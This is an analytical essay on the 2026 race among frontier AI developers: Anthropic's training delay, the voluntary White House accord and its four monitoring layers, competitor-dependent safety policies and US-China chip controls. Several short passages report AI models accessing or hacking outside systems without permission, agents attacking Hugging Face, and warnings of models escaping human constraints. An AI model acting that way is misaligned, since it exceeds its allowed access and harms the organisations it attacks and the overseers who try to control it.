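By the end of November, Anthropic had accepted some delay on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei, its CEO, said this wait could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The company had also paused the general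 release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

| Measure | Announced | Does it depend on others? | Main cost to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | September | No | Privacy |
| Common standards and limits on pace | September | Yes, on other companies and government | Speed, which rivals lose too |
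| Agreements with authoritarian governments | September | Yes, on other countries | Speed, which rivals lose too |
| Delay to pretraining | November | No | At least six weeks on one model |
| Wait before using a new model for research | November | No | Up to 14 days of help from each model |
| Pause in general release | November | No | Revenue |

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". At the past year's rate, six weeks of progress is about 2.3 points on Epoch's index, where Anthropic's best model and OpenAI's were roughly level. Anthropic could therefore lose first place because of the delay. It will probably lose less than 2.3 points, though, since researchers can work on other things while one training run waits.

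The 14-day wait is harder to defend as a serious restraint. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once AI began to improve itself. Six waits would total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model.

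In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a small lead can take few precautions, and Anthropic's precautions have been small so far. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer with a small lead may gain by slowing down first if its rivals might follow. Anthropic's actions fit either model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects rivals to follow because they compete for job candidates, a factor that neither model includes. He says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company and that this company's success also speeds up the whole field.

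There is some precedent for developers copying a rival's safety measures. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies adopted scaling policies within months of Anthropic's first one. These policies tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leader that races to set an example encourages its rivals to copy the racing too. He also notes that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

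### How rivals responded

People at many AI companies already wanted a coordinated way to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people signed a statement that began among the staff of frontier developers. According to The Decoder, it warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The AI Daily Brief lists signatories from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines, which were both behind. The statement asks for a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026), which is what players in an assurance game would prefer.

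Rival chief executives supported Amodei within days. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) quotes Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". Musk wrote "Dario is right". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators and that companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

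A trailing developer gives up little by supporting a slowdown, because a leader that slows down is easier to catch. Delaying its own products is better evidence of caution. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that OpenAI had postponed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra behind Anthropic's model, so a trailing developer accepted some disadvantage to take more care.

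OpenAI also said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence. But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

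On 29 September, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports.

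The accord creates no legal duties. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord names no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that covenants without the sword are but words, so he would have expected the accord to achieve little.

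The four layers also set no limit on speed. Because the auditors report to each company's own board, a company would not learn from them whether its rivals were secretly racing. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead. That agency could compare the companies, but it would still need the power to act on what it learned.

### Promises that depend on competitors

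Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly. *Time* reported that the new policy committed Anthropic to a delay if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

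That condition makes the first view company policy, since it calls for the most care when Anthropic is ahead. Whether Anthropic is ahead can depend on the ranking used. In September, it led on Artificial Analysis' index but not on Epoch's.

Other companies' safety policies also take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making the adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

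The reasoning is that one company's precautions achieve less if a rival is already causing the same danger. This holds for some precautions, such as refusing to help with a weapon that another company's model will help build. It is much weaker for others, because a second company that loses control of its own AI adds a new danger. If every company has such a clause, one careless rival could also lead them all to lower their standards, much as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model undercut one another.

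In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement arguing that the company's safety reputation hides its part in the race. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) says the Center for AI Safety organised the statement, but the centre says in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it joined the coalition.

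The signatories include safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The centre objects that Anthropic has weakened its pause commitment, presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, and has lobbied to weaken safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, warned of a company that convinces itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". Tan's saviour premium describes the same danger, in which a developer races because it trusts itself more than its rivals.

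Anthropic had answered a similar complaint about lobbying in October, after the press obtained a draft bill it had shared with some congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, as saying that the draft put Anthropic's existing proposals into legal language and that newer ideas such as pacing were not ready. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak draft suggests that the company would be content with a weak law.

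Amodei's second essay, published 12 days after the statement, addresses the charge that Anthropic is racing. He denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Both sides can cite events from 2026. In February, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, but in November it slowed down anyway. The slowdown suggests that Anthropic is somewhat willing to accept a disadvantage, but it can end the slowdown whenever it likes, whereas the promise was meant to hold even when keeping it was inconvenient.

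### Whether trailing companies take less care

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks independent experts to grade companies' safety practices. Its December 2025 index gave these overall grades.

| Company | Grade |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

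The companies with the three best grades were also the main contenders for first place in capability, as the second view would predict. But within each group, grades did not closely follow capability. Google had one of the strongest models at the time and ranked third on grades. xAI had been much closer to the frontier than Meta, yet both got a D.

The grades also partly measure how much a company publishes. A large safety team can write long policies and test reports, and a poorer company may lack these documents even if it takes no unusual risks. No company, including the leaders, got better than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from AI that people might not be able to control.

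Trailing companies have differed in their willingness to make commitments. In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and so did Mistral, which was well behind them. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral's decision to sign suggests that being behind is not enough to make a company avoid commitments.

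Google is a more useful case because its position changed. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had comparable language models but kept them from the public, partly to protect its reputation. In January 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Google planned to speed up its reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following month. The company waited while it felt secure, then hurried after a rival overtook it. This fits both of the first two views, although the risks it was considering were mostly embarrassment and misinformation.

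Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had a model before ChatGPT appeared but delayed its release because it did not want to start a race. Anthropic was then a small company with no established lead to protect, and OpenAI's release started the race anyway. Amodei said the delay had real commercial consequences.

Companies that have just caught up may need the closest watching. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report on the model. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without one. Both models led some rankings when they appeared, so neither company was hopelessly behind. These cases give some support to Stafford and colleagues' claim that the most dangerous followers are those with a realistic chance of winning, but a late report does not prove that a company skipped the tests.

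Accidents have not been limited to either leading or trailing developers. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission during tests. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report would be misleading, because a company that tests more and hides less will report more.

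### American pressure on China

The clearest evidence for the third view comes from American policy. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The following month, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It said China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

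This resembles Hobbes's anticipation, with export licences in place of force, but the US government has not applied pressure consistently. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. A government that cared only about its lead would have refused. Then, on 19 November 2026, a new rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

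Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times*. Moonshot makes the strongest Chinese model on the Intelligence Index, so such a delay would widen the gap between the two countries' best models.

Leading companies have supported this pressure and sometimes given up revenue to do so. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling its models to Chinese-owned companies. Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025) reports that these sales had been worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Amodei wanted similar limits on chips. In a paper on how competition between the United States and China might look in 2028, Anthropic urges democracies to protect their lead in computing power and avoid helping China catch up.

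Amodei treats putting pressure on China and taking precautions as parts of one plan. He wants the United States to seek safety agreements with it while "holding the line on export controls". In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. On this reasoning, chip controls give the leader more time to work on safety.

So far, the American government has done much more to protect the country's lead than to use it for safety. It has imposed binding controls on exports to China, while the accord it asked its own companies to sign is voluntary. When China's leader visited in September 2026, it agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline helps both countries respond to an accident but does not slow AI development in either.

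### China's response

China has shown that a country behind in AI can still hurt the leader. In October 2025, it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths. Manufacturers need these metals for magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment, and China dominates their processing. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese-owned companies.

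This is a mild form of what the fourth view predicts. China did not need sabotage or better AI, because American industry depended on something China controlled. The truce also depended on both sides remaining vulnerable, so each has a reason to find other suppliers before the next dispute.

There is less evidence that China is gambling on safety to catch up. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These are ambitious targets for using AI throughout the economy, which is different from racing to build the most powerful system.

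Chinese rules on public AI services have been stricter than American federal ones in some respects. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to register with the authorities, and many have had to pass a security assessment. Much of these rules is meant to keep politically unacceptable content off the internet, so they are weak evidence that the Chinese government is concerned about losing control of AI.

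On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

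A desperate follower would be unlikely to promise stricter rules for itself. But a country that is behind also benefits if everyone accepts limits, because those limits would bind the leader first. And the poor grades of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba suggest that official concern had not yet changed much inside Chinese companies by late 2025. Laws with deadlines and penalties would be better evidence than essays.

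### Other explanations

Anthropic's interests could explain its call for a slowdown just as well as its fears do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, with a claimed potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that bound every developer would help preserve Anthropic's position, and a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff. The six-week delay is harder to explain this way, because it gave rivals time to catch up. But even a sincere leading developer would often recommend what benefits it, so the recommendation alone is not enough to establish Anthropic's motive.

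Law can also produce behaviour that looks like restraint. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls, so this should not count as a voluntary pause by the leading company. California's rules on publishing safety frameworks apply to large developers whatever their rank, and could also make leaders and followers look more alike than they would without the rules.

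Differences in the companies' values are the hardest explanation to rule out. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because of concerns about safety, and it held back a model in 2022 when it had little or no lead. It might therefore be more careful than Meta even if the two companies swapped places. Google's change of pace after ChatGPT partly avoids this problem because the same people ran the company before and after its position changed, but it is a single case.

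There are also only about ten companies to compare, and they watch one another closely. OpenAI promised to bring in evaluators days after Anthropic did, so the two promises are not independent observations. Anthropic's timing also has more than one possible explanation. It dropped its pause commitment in a close race and called for pacing when it was ahead on one index, as the first view predicts. But between those decisions, AI progress sped up and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei cites those events as his reasons. If Anthropic's lead shrinks in 2027 while the danger stays the same, whether it keeps its 14-day wait will be better evidence than its actions in 2026.
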